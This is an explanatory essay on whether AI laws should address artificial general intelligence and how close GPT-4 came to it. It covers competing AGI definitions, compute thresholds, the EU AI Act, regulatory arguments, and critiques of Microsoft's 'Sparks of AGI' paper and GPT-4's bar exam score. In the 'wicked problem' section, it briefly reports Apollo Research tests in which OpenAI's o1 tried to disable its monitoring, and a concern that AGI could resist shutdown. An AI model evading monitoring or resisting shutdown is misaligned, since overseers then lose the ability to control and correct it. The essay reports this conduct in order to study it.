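# Should AI regulation cover artificial general intelligence, and how close is GPT-4 to it?

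## What artificial general intelligence means and what GPT-4 was

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. There is no agreed test for it. GPT-4 is a language model, a program that produces text, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. Some writers have since argued that GPT-4 is a sign that AGI is near, and that lawmakers wrote their AI rules for today's products and left AGI out.

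Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on military technologies. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, give this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They concede that the field still has no clear framework for measuring how far away AGI is.

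### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does a clearly bounded task or set of tasks, sometimes better than human experts. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein better than the world's top scientists.

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), on its page *International AI safety report 2025*, gives writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples. GPT-4 is a general-purpose system. The term refers only to breadth, so a system can qualify even if it does some tasks badly. The EU AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" in much the same sense and does not require human-level ability.

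The terms "general-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are easy to confuse. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in assessing general-purpose AI. In *AI Safety Report 2026*, the German news site heise online described the subject as "general artificial intelligence". That may be just a translation error, but a reader would think the experts had assessed AGI.

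To count as AGI, a system must handle a wide range of tasks and do them well, though not everyone accepts the second requirement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that GPT-4 and its rivals were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues responded in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general in the relevant sense. Researchers have not agreed on any example of AGI, although OpenAI stated in 2026 that it has arrived.

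Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed example of it either. Its definitions sometimes overlap with those of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions of AGI, including one under which an AI must beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which most people would call superintelligence. Some bills make the opposite mistake and define superintelligence so broadly that it includes AGI.

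### Three kinds of definition

One family of definitions compares the machine's mental abilities with a person's. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they break down into ten abilities. They describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so a high score would not predict how many jobs a system could take over. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but a different ten. They would give the system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school the same tasks under the same conditions, and report what share of the adults the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample. They think even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further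 scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues see some merit in this definition because it ignores how a machine works inside and relies on economic value, which one can at least try to measure. But they note that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, have no clear price. A company could also hold a system capable of most jobs that never produces that value because, for legal or social reasons, it isn't put to work. OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI only as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said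 in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time.

Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. They rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does that well. They place software without AI, such as a calculator, below these levels. To earn a rating, a general system must reach the required performance on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on a few.

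| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
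| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English competes only with that of people fluent in English.

Under this scheme, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Level 1 general AI, "Emerging AGI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, reports this correctly, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) incorrectly says that they placed the models at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of AGI. The mistake probably comes from one entry in Morris and colleagues' chart, which lists language models under Competent Narrow AI, but only for a subset of tasks such as short essays and simple coding. They rated the models as emerging on most tasks, including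 mathematics and getting facts right. The chart names ChatGPT and not GPT-4, but paying ChatGPT users already had GPT-4 by then, and Morris and colleagues put the whole class of models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had called AGI at the Emerging level.

The label "Emerging AGI" can also be misread to mean that a system is already AGI. Morris and colleagues think that Level 2, which no public system had reached when they wrote, best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and they match the definition in OpenAI's charter with Level 4. A Level 2 system could therefore be AGI under one respectable definition and two levels short of it under another, so a legislator who writes "AGI" into a statute has to choose a definition.

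Morris and colleagues offer no test for their levels of AGI. They leave open which tasks count and decline to say what share of them a system must pass. They say it is easier to show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that dividing systems into narrow and general makes generality a yes-or-no matter, and they propose five degrees of it instead.

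Morris and colleagues take two positions that matter for law. They hold that whether a system counts as AGI depends on what it can do, even if nobody has released it. They also separate ability from autonomy, which the charter includes in its definition, because people could build an AGI and choose to let it act only when asked. It is less settled whether to judge the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, since developers seldom disclose enough for outsiders to isolate the model. They admit the awkward result that a model then seems to gain intelligence when someone adds tools to it, as if a person became cleverer on being handed a calculator.

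### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). It first trained a neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast collection of publicly available and licensed documents. The training software compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network to predict better. The resulting model can continue any text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, and further training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's abilities came mainly from the first stage, while the second made it follow instructions but did not improve its exam scores.

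GPT-4 could take in text and images and produce text. At launch, the public could use only text input, while OpenAI tested image input with a single partner. Subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, could use GPT-4 up to a usage cap, and developers joined a waiting list for the API, which lets other software use the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew attention mostly for its exam results. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practice. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th. Because some exam questions were in the training data, OpenAI also ran each exam without them and reported the lower score. The model's failures received less attention. GPT-4 scored below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and between the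 8th and 22nd on a school exam in English literature. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the coding site Leetcode. OpenAI called GPT-4 less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. The model confidently stated falsehoods and made simple reasoning errors.

GPT-4 had two further limits that are directly relevant to AGI. It did not learn from experience, because nothing users told it after training changed the model. Most of its knowledge stopped at September 2021. It also had no memory from one conversation to the next. Beyond its training, it could use only the text of the current conversation, and the standard version could hold 8,192 tokens, roughly a dozen pages. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored it zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information.

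OpenAI has retired GPT-4. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, as Engadget's *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture* reported in advance and TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* confirmed afterwards. Developers had access for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due for retirement, gives shutdown dates of 26 March 2026 for the launch version and 23 October 2026 for the last standard version. By 18 November, GPT-4 was no longer on OpenAI's list of pending shutdowns, and the company was directing developers who still used GPT-5 toward models of the GPT-6 generation. On OpenAI's developer forum, under the heading *Deprecation notice*, some customers objected to losing models they had relied on for years, above all the versions they had tuned to their own needs. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which remained available after GPT-4 was retired, are later models despite their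 names.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, explains a floating-point operation as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. One can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the length of the training run in seconds.

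OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, model size and hardware, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the company with setting a precedent for openness because it published strengths, limits and safety findings together. That credit is fair for what OpenAI published, but several AI laws now depend on training compute, which outsiders have had to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, based on its training hardware and the length of the run, and marks the estimate as low in precision. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses an estimate of 90 to 100 days for the training run. Together, these estimates imply about 2.5 billion billion operations per second for three months.

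Why would a legislator count arithmetic? Partly because it sidesteps the quarrel over definitions: a developer can know its compute before the model exists, while nobody can yet say which test marks an AGI. And compute does tell something about what will come out. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in guessing the next token, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

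Here C is the training compute, L is the loss, and a, b and c are constants that the engineers fit to the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows, but never below c. Shortly after training began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The loss does not directly measure what a model can do. OpenAI could also predict GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of small programming problems, but it wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, for example, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

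Compute has since become a rougher proxy for capability. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, at least if one counts only the final run and not the experiments before it. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act. The first model it estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025. On the trend at the time, about 30 models would have passed that level by the start of 2027. Lee calculated that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data center in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month.

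Arguments that begin with GPT-4 and end with a call for AGI laws involve two questions, whether the system is near AGI and whether the law covers it. The first depends on how AGI is defined and on tests of the system's abilities. The second depends on the law's trigger, the condition that makes a system subject to its duties. A trigger based on the number of computing operations can cover a model that nobody would call an AGI.

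## The argument that AI rules leave out AGI

In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. *From AI to AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)*, a seven-page note by Peter Ide-Kostic (2023), urged the EU to go further than the draft. Ide-Kostic, then a visiting scholar at the University of California San Diego on an EU fellowship, objected that the draft addressed neither the misuse of AI by malicious actors nor alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human values. He expected AGI to make both problems worse. He argued that a malicious group could use AGI to build weapons that make complex decisions, or to run cyberattacks that adapt to the defences they meet. AGI could also replace people at any intellectual task, whereas narrow AI automates particular ones.

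Ide-Kostic wrote that most experts expected AGI "in the coming years", and machines that could also act in the physical world like humans by 2030. He called GPT-4 the leading sign of this. In the note, he cited no survey of experts and asserted that digital intelligence already "surpasses human capabilities". He was more careful in a much longer report of the same month, *Better law-making on AI technologies in a digital age* (2023), which placed GPT-4 between narrow AI and AGI because it outperformed people in some areas but could not learn any new task as nimbly as a person can. He added that when AGI arrives depends on how it is defined. He relied on Microsoft's experiments of March 2023 for his account of GPT-4's abilities.

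He made four recommendations to the EU: pass laws on the risks peculiar to AGI, form a "Democratic Technology Alliance" with other democracies, decide how far to depend on foreign countries for AGI, and have the European Parliament watch the leading companies more closely. Many of the detailed proposals in the longer report have little to do with AGI. Under these, developers would need consent before training on personal data, users could move their data between services, companies would report leaks of their models to the authorities, and judges could ban systems built or used for political disinformation. Lawmakers could have applied all of these proposals to GPT-4.

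Ide-Kostic also listed 17 possible thresholds for regulating AGI but gave no figure for any of them. A developer knows some of these measures in advance, such as model size and computing power, but others, such as autonomy and performance across many tasks, require tests on a finished model. The effect on employment would show only after people had used the system for some time, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent harm. Energy use is an ambiguous threshold, because he would scrutinise systems that use a great deal of energy but remarks that efficient systems often have the more advanced design.

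### The argument in premises

Other writers have made similar arguments since. Cheng and Gong (2024), in *Appraising Regulatory Framework Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Under Digital Humanism*, argue from Zhejiang University in China that governments may need to overhaul their rules for generative AI to prepare for AGI. Astromskis (2027), in *Regulation of Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a complete legal framework for it. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

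1. Current AI rules attach to particular uses or products.
2. AGI would have no fixed use.
3. AGI may come soon, and GPT-4 is evidence of this.
4. Laws take years to make.
5. Therefore, lawmakers should write rules that cover AGI now.

The legal claim that rules attach to uses was largely true of the EU's first draft of the AI Act. Ide-Kostic quotes a draft clause under which selling a general-purpose AI system would not in itself make the system subject to the Act. The strictest duties would apply only if someone set it up for a high-risk purpose. But he also reports that two parliamentary committees voted on 11 May 2023 to add provisions on general-purpose AI, so lawmakers were already closing the gap he complained of when he wrote. The final Act puts duties on general-purpose models whatever their use.

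The claim that AGI would have no fixed use follows more or less from the word "general". It is also true of GPT-4, which could draft an email or rank job applicants without meeting any strict definition of AGI. A law that regulates AI only by its use therefore has trouble covering general-purpose models, even if nobody ever builds an AGI.

Only the claim that AGI may come soon is a forecast, and experts were more divided on it than Ide-Kostic suggested. Cheng and Gong report that the AI researcher Andrew Ng thought AGI might take several decades or more, while Sam Altman projected that it would arrive in 2030 or 2031. Shane Legg saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered the whole notion unrealistic.

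The EU's AI Act is a fair example of how laws can take years. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years later, and its duties began to apply in stages after that. Changing a law can be quicker than making one. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a reply to an EU advisory committee that had brought up the pace of AI development, the Commission points out that it can update elements of the Act through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself under powers the law gives it. It can do this only where the Act allows, so a wholly new duty for AGI might still need a new law.

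If GPT-4 was far from AGI, the claims about law would still hold, as would the point that AGI has no fixed use. The forecast would lose the evidence Ide-Kostic relied on most, and the argument would be much less urgent. It would still support rules for general-purpose models, but the case for rules specifically for AGI would need other evidence that AGI is coming.

### AGI as a "wicked problem"

In *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (2025), Yeliz Figen Doker makes a case for early action that does not depend on GPT-4. Doker takes the idea of a wicked problem from Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who introduced it in 1973 to describe the difficulties of social planning. People disagree about how to define a wicked problem they face, and every attempt to solve it changes it. A tame problem, by contrast, can be stated clearly, and experts can check whether a solution is right. Rittel and Webber listed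 ten characteristics of wicked problems, and Doker finds all of them in AGI.

Several features of wicked problems bear directly on law. They have no definitive formulation, which makes them hard to legislate for because a statute needs settled terms. Engineers may see AGI as a matter of better algorithms and economists may see it as a threat to jobs, so each group will want a different law.

A wicked problem also has no stopping point. Doker thinks AGI might go on improving itself and resist attempts to switch it off. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to have a way for people to stop them, but Doker doubts that such a control would work on an AGI. As evidence, Doker cites tests of OpenAI's o1 model by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. When o1 was told to pursue a goal at all costs, it tried to disable its monitoring in 5 percent of cases.

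Attempts to solve a wicked problem are hard to undo. Doker counts the EU's decision to leave AGI out of the Act as one such attempt, because other countries follow the EU's lead. For instance, a bill sent to Turkey's parliament in June 2024 drew heavily on the Act. Doker argues that even a mention of AGI in the Act's preamble could have started a wider discussion.

Doker wants regulators to start before AGI exists and to keep revising their rules as they learn. Doker's proposals include international cooperation and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision.

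This is a good argument against settling the matter with a single AGI statute, but a weaker one for treating AGI as a special case. Doker cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who holds that all new technologies pose wicked problems. According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), Marchant's examples include 3D printing. If 3D printing is a wicked problem too, calling AGI one cannot show that it needs its own rules. Nor does irreversibility always favour acting early, since a bad law can be as hard to correct as the lack of one. Doker accepts that rules could do lasting damage by being too strict as well as too lenient, but does not propose a trigger that regulators could use to decide which systems to watch.

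### The objection that it is too early

Legislators who regulate AGI before it exists have to guess how it will work and what harm it will do. If they guess wrong, companies bear the cost of useless rules and the public thinks it is safer than it is. Simon Chesterman, in *From Ethics to Law*, says that regulating general AI is particularly difficult because it involves many "unknown unknowns". Hatta (2025), in *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI*, reports that several scholars think it is premature to regulate technologies that do not exist and may never exist.

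Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie (*Artificial general intelligence*, 2024) also think that AGI is a long way off and that fears of a malicious superintelligence are excessive. They describe language models as parrots that give probable answers and say that ChatGPT does not support logical reasoning. That description does not fit later models. Their other reason is that human values took far too long to evolve for anyone to reproduce them in a few decades. This argument does not depend on what any one model can do. But it is a reason to doubt that a machine will share human values, and a machine could match people at most tasks without sharing them.

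The usual reply concerns timing. Tobias Mahler made it in *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a 2022 chapter that predates GPT-4. According to Doker, Mahler warns that if developers deploy AGI before specific rules exist, regulators will lose the chance to shape its use in advance and may lack the time and expertise to catch up. He connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody knows enough about a new technology to regulate it well, and by the time they do, the technology is hard to change. AGI makes the dilemma worse because nobody knows when the early stage will end. If AGI systems improved themselves quickly, the late stage could follow almost at once.

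Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie's practical proposals are close to Mahler's. Despite their doubts, they propose national licences for any new AGI and safety tests in controlled environments before anyone deploys it. Thinking AGI is distant is consistent with wanting the law in place before it arrives.

The objection is stronger against some rules than others. Hatta lists seven problems that AGI might cause for data protection. One is that an AGI might decide for itself what data to collect and so get around consent rules designed for human collectors. Legislators writing a detailed statute on that problem today would have to guess how such a system works. They would need much less foresight to require developers to tell the government about a powerful new model or to test it before release.

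### The objection that nobody can define AGI

A law must let people know in advance whether it applies to them, and no definition of AGI yet makes that possible. Schuett, in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), examined definitions of "AI" against the requirements for a legal definition and doubted that any could meet them all. Many compare machines with human intelligence, whose meaning is itself disputed. A definition that relies on a test is also inadequate, because courts could not run the test in every case. A vague definition leaves judges to decide what the law covers. Definitions of AGI share these problems and must also settle what counts as "general".

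Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a deeper objection in *AGI is not a milestone*, summarised by Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center (2025). They agree that AGI has no accepted definition but say this misses the point, because if AGI were such a momentous milestone, it should be obvious when someone had built it. In their view, AI's effects come gradually as people adopt it, with no sudden change at any level of ability. On this view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on, even if the term were perfectly defined.

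Experience with AI laws gives some support to the practical worry. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act stalled and failed, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* links this to legal scholars' criticism of its definitions. The EU passed its AI Act, but in November 2024 two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission what the term "AI system" covered. Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025) reports that the Commission's answer came months later and left questions open. Unclear terms can slow a law down and make it harder to follow, but the EU's experience shows that they don't always keep it from passing.

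Schuett proposes dropping the word "AI" and instead defining the sources of the risks that lawmakers want to reduce. A similar approach to AGI would regulate, say, models that can help build biological weapons, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. This also answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. A legal line doesn't have to mark a sudden change. People don't suddenly become wiser on the day they reach voting age, for example. But the line must be connected to some risk, and people must be able to tell which side of it they are on. The term "AGI" meets neither requirement well. Hatta, for instance, defines it as a system that can improve or copy itself, and a system could do that while being worse than people at most other things.

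### The objection that AGI distracts from present harms

Legislators and regulators have limited time. If they spend it on AGI, which may never exist, they have less for discrimination, false information and other harms that AI already causes. Companies may even prefer a focus on AGI, since rules for a future system cost them nothing today.

A dispute over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models shows that protections against present harms can weaken while officials write rules for the most capable models, as critics fear. The code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that the latest draft had made it "entirely voluntary" to assess and reduce various risks to fundamental rights and democracy.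 The dispute does not show that concern about AGI caused this change, and companies had their own reasons to want fewer duties.

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) reject the choice between addressing AI's present risks and its future ones. They argue that AI's risks are wide-ranging and that law should regulate AI as a technology as well as its particular applications. One rule can then serve several purposes. For example, an outside test of a model before release can check for both discrimination and help with weapons. Ide-Kostic wrote his proposals on privacy and disinformation for AGI, but they would also have reduced harms that existed in 2023.

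*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compares the views behind a scenario of very rapid AI progress with the view that AI will spread gradually, like other technologies. The two camps' long-term forecasts differ fundamentally, but their near-term policy priorities largely converge. The distraction objection is therefore stronger against laws that deal only with AGI, and against assigning scarce staff to AGI, than against concern about AGI as such.

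### The objection that existing rules already reach AGI

A law can cover AGI without naming it. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model sets no upper limit on ability, so it would still cover a model as able as a person. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), providers of models that pose systemic risks, for example because they are very capable, must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. On this view, Ide-Kostic's demand has largely been met, and a separate AGI law would only add a second set of disputed definitions.

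Doker disagrees, arguing that the Act still treats AI as a product and ignores a system's autonomy and its ability to improve itself. Part of the complaint is that the Act does not name AGI. But Doker notes that the Act's definition of general-purpose AI closely resembles definitions of AGI, which is a reason to think the Act would apply. A more serious gap is the exception at the end of the definition for models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, since a company might do a great deal with an AGI before selling it.

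Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, welcome new proposals to prevent the misuse of AI but call them insufficient while the leading companies race toward AGI. Rules against misuse target people with bad intentions. They do little about a system that causes harm without anyone telling it to, which is the alignment problem that Ide-Kostic said the draft Act ignored.

Rules also need people to enforce them. In 2026, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The Commission answered that its AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission has also called its thinking on AI agents, which carry out tasks with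 some independence, "only preliminary". The Act's broad definitions do not settle how the office's staff should judge a system unlike those they have seen.

### Measures that make sense either way

The case for some measures does not depend on the forecast. A 2024 article in TIME, written after former insiders testified at a US Senate hearing that the leading companies were seriously trying to build AGI, called for companies to tell the government what is going on with their most powerful systems, and for mandatory security to stop anyone from stealing them. It described these as light-touch measures that "would be sensible even if AGI weren't a possibility".

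GPT-4 needed protection from theft whether or not it was a step toward AGI, because a thief could have used it without OpenAI's safeguards. If it was such a step, a theft would matter more. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that for long stretches he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

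Transparency has a similar appeal, because a government that sees companies' internal test results need not rely on the conflicting forecasts of Altman and LeCun. It could begin with light duties and add stricter ones if the results justified them. But learning that a company has built a dangerous system does not give a government the power to stop its release. A legislature that wanted the government to have that power in time would have to grant it beforehand and say which systems it covers.

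## Microsoft's 2023 experiments with GPT-4 and the tests that answered them

Ide-Kostic took his account of GPT-4's abilities from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper that Microsoft researchers published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released the model. Its lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, headed a machine learning group at Microsoft Research. According to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article, no major technology company had published a claim as bold as the paper's before.

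The Microsoft paper, as quoted in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023), defines AGI as having broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above the human level. It concludes that one could reasonably regard GPT-4 as an early, though "still incomplete", form of AGI. "Incomplete" was an important qualification, because GPT-4 lacked two of the abilities in the definition. It did not learn from experience, and Bubeck said that it could not plan ahead.

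### The experiments

Bubeck and his colleagues began testing in 2022, while OpenAI was still developing GPT-4. OpenAI had not yet trained the version they tested to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said it was more powerful than the version later released to the public. The researchers made up new problems, gave them to the model and judged the answers themselves. Synced's *Microsoft Does a Deep Dive on GPT-4, Finds "Sparks of AGI"* reports that they borrowed this approach from psychology as an alternative to the usual AI benchmarks.

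Microsoft's researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. It suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top of them to make a flat surface for the bottle and nail. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a program to assess someone's risk of diabetes, and a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife in support of an electron's campaign for US president. GPT-4's training data is unlikely to have included an answer to a request as odd as the last one.

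GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn won Bubeck over. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), he described asking the model to draw one in TikZ, a language for making diagrams with code. The drawing was crude but had a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online, so he concluded that the model had some concept of what a unicorn is. The researchers later deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did. This was a better test than the drawing, because the model had to work out from the code where the horn belonged.

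### Why the researchers avoided benchmarks

One of Bubeck's reasons for testing GPT-4 this way was that he did not know what was in its training data, which might have included any published test. His example was BIG-bench, a large set of tasks from Google that contains a secret string of characters. A model should be able to reproduce the string only if the tasks have leaked into its training data, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. OpenAI confirmed the leak in its technical report but wrote that only portions of BIG-bench had got in, by accident. It left the benchmark out of its results.

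The existing benchmarks were also too easy for GPT-4, and many cannot score creative work. For example, a film review by a model may differ from the one in the answer key because it is worse or because it is better.

Another problem is that tests designed for people take some human abilities for granted. GPT-4 passed a website's mock interviews for software engineering jobs and outscored all of the site's human users on the Amazon one. Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. GPT-4 would not have remembered one day's work the next day, and interviewers don't check whether candidates can.

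Bubeck also acknowledged the model's limits. In one example, it was given 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asked to change a single digit on the left to get a different total, such as 615. A person can try the digits in turn and find that changing 21 to 22 gives 615. GPT-4 picked a digit without testing any, and when the choice was wrong, it kept generating justifications for it. Bubeck attributed this to the model writing one word at a time, so that its mistakes become part of the text it continues.

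He thought GPT-4's clearest limit was that it could not discover anything new, such as a proof of a theorem that no human could prove. He wondered what would happen if a later model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. AI systems have since passed this limit by proving theorems that no human had proved.

### Weaknesses of the study

Bubeck's objections to benchmarks are sound, but the first also applies to his own method. Without access to the training data, he could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen problems similar to his. In *Controlling AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) complained that scientists had no access to that data or to information about how the model worked.

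Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because only Microsoft and OpenAI had the early version of GPT-4. If the public version failed at one of the tasks, Microsoft could answer that it had tested a stronger model.

The Microsoft researchers also chose the problems and graded the answers. One good drawing of a unicorn shows that GPT-4 could draw one, but not how often it would fail. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, told the New York Times that such behaviours were "not always consistent". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the researchers themselves called their approach subjective and informal in the paper's introduction.

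Sap went further and called the paper an example of companies using the research paper format for public relations. Microsoft, the researchers' employer, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and stood to gain if people believed that GPT-4 was close to AGI. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, said they chose the word "sparks" partly to capture other researchers' imagination. Both facts are reasons to want independent tests, though Bubeck and his colleagues also published failures that would have been left out of marketing material.

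Coding shows why independent tests matter. Bubeck called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" on the podcast. In the same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had solved 31 of 41 easy problems from Leetcode, but only 21 of 80 medium ones and hardly any of the hard ones. The early version may have been better at programming, or the mock interviews may have used questions that were common in the training data, but nobody outside the two companies could find out.

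The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could do a surprising variety of things, including some nobody had trained it to do. But a claim to human-level ability depends on how reliably the model did them, which the study does little to establish.

### Exam scores

Exams avoid some of these problems because they have fixed questions and many human scores to compare with. Besides doing well on the bar exam, GPT-4 scored 169 out of 170 on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for applicants to American graduate schools, which put it around the 99th percentile. It reached only about the 54th percentile on the writing section, no better than GPT-3.5. It also scored lower on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for younger pupils, than on the AMC 12 for older ones, with 30 and 60 points out of 150. It is hard to imagine a person with these scores, which is a reason not to interpret a model's exam score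 the way one would interpret a student's.

GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score on the bar exam drew the most attention. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had given no source for the percentile. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and the figure appears to come from a chart for the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than July candidates. Among July candidates, GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 was only at about the 68th percentile.

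Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would compare with people taking the exam for the first time, and with those who passed. He assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 287.6. He worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. On this curve about 62 percent of first-timers score below 298, and about 31 percent score below 270, the most common pass mark. The share of successful candidates whom GPT-4 beat is therefore

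(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45 percent.

The abstract of the paper gives 48 percent, which is the figure in Martínez's own table for a score of 300.

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Those who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

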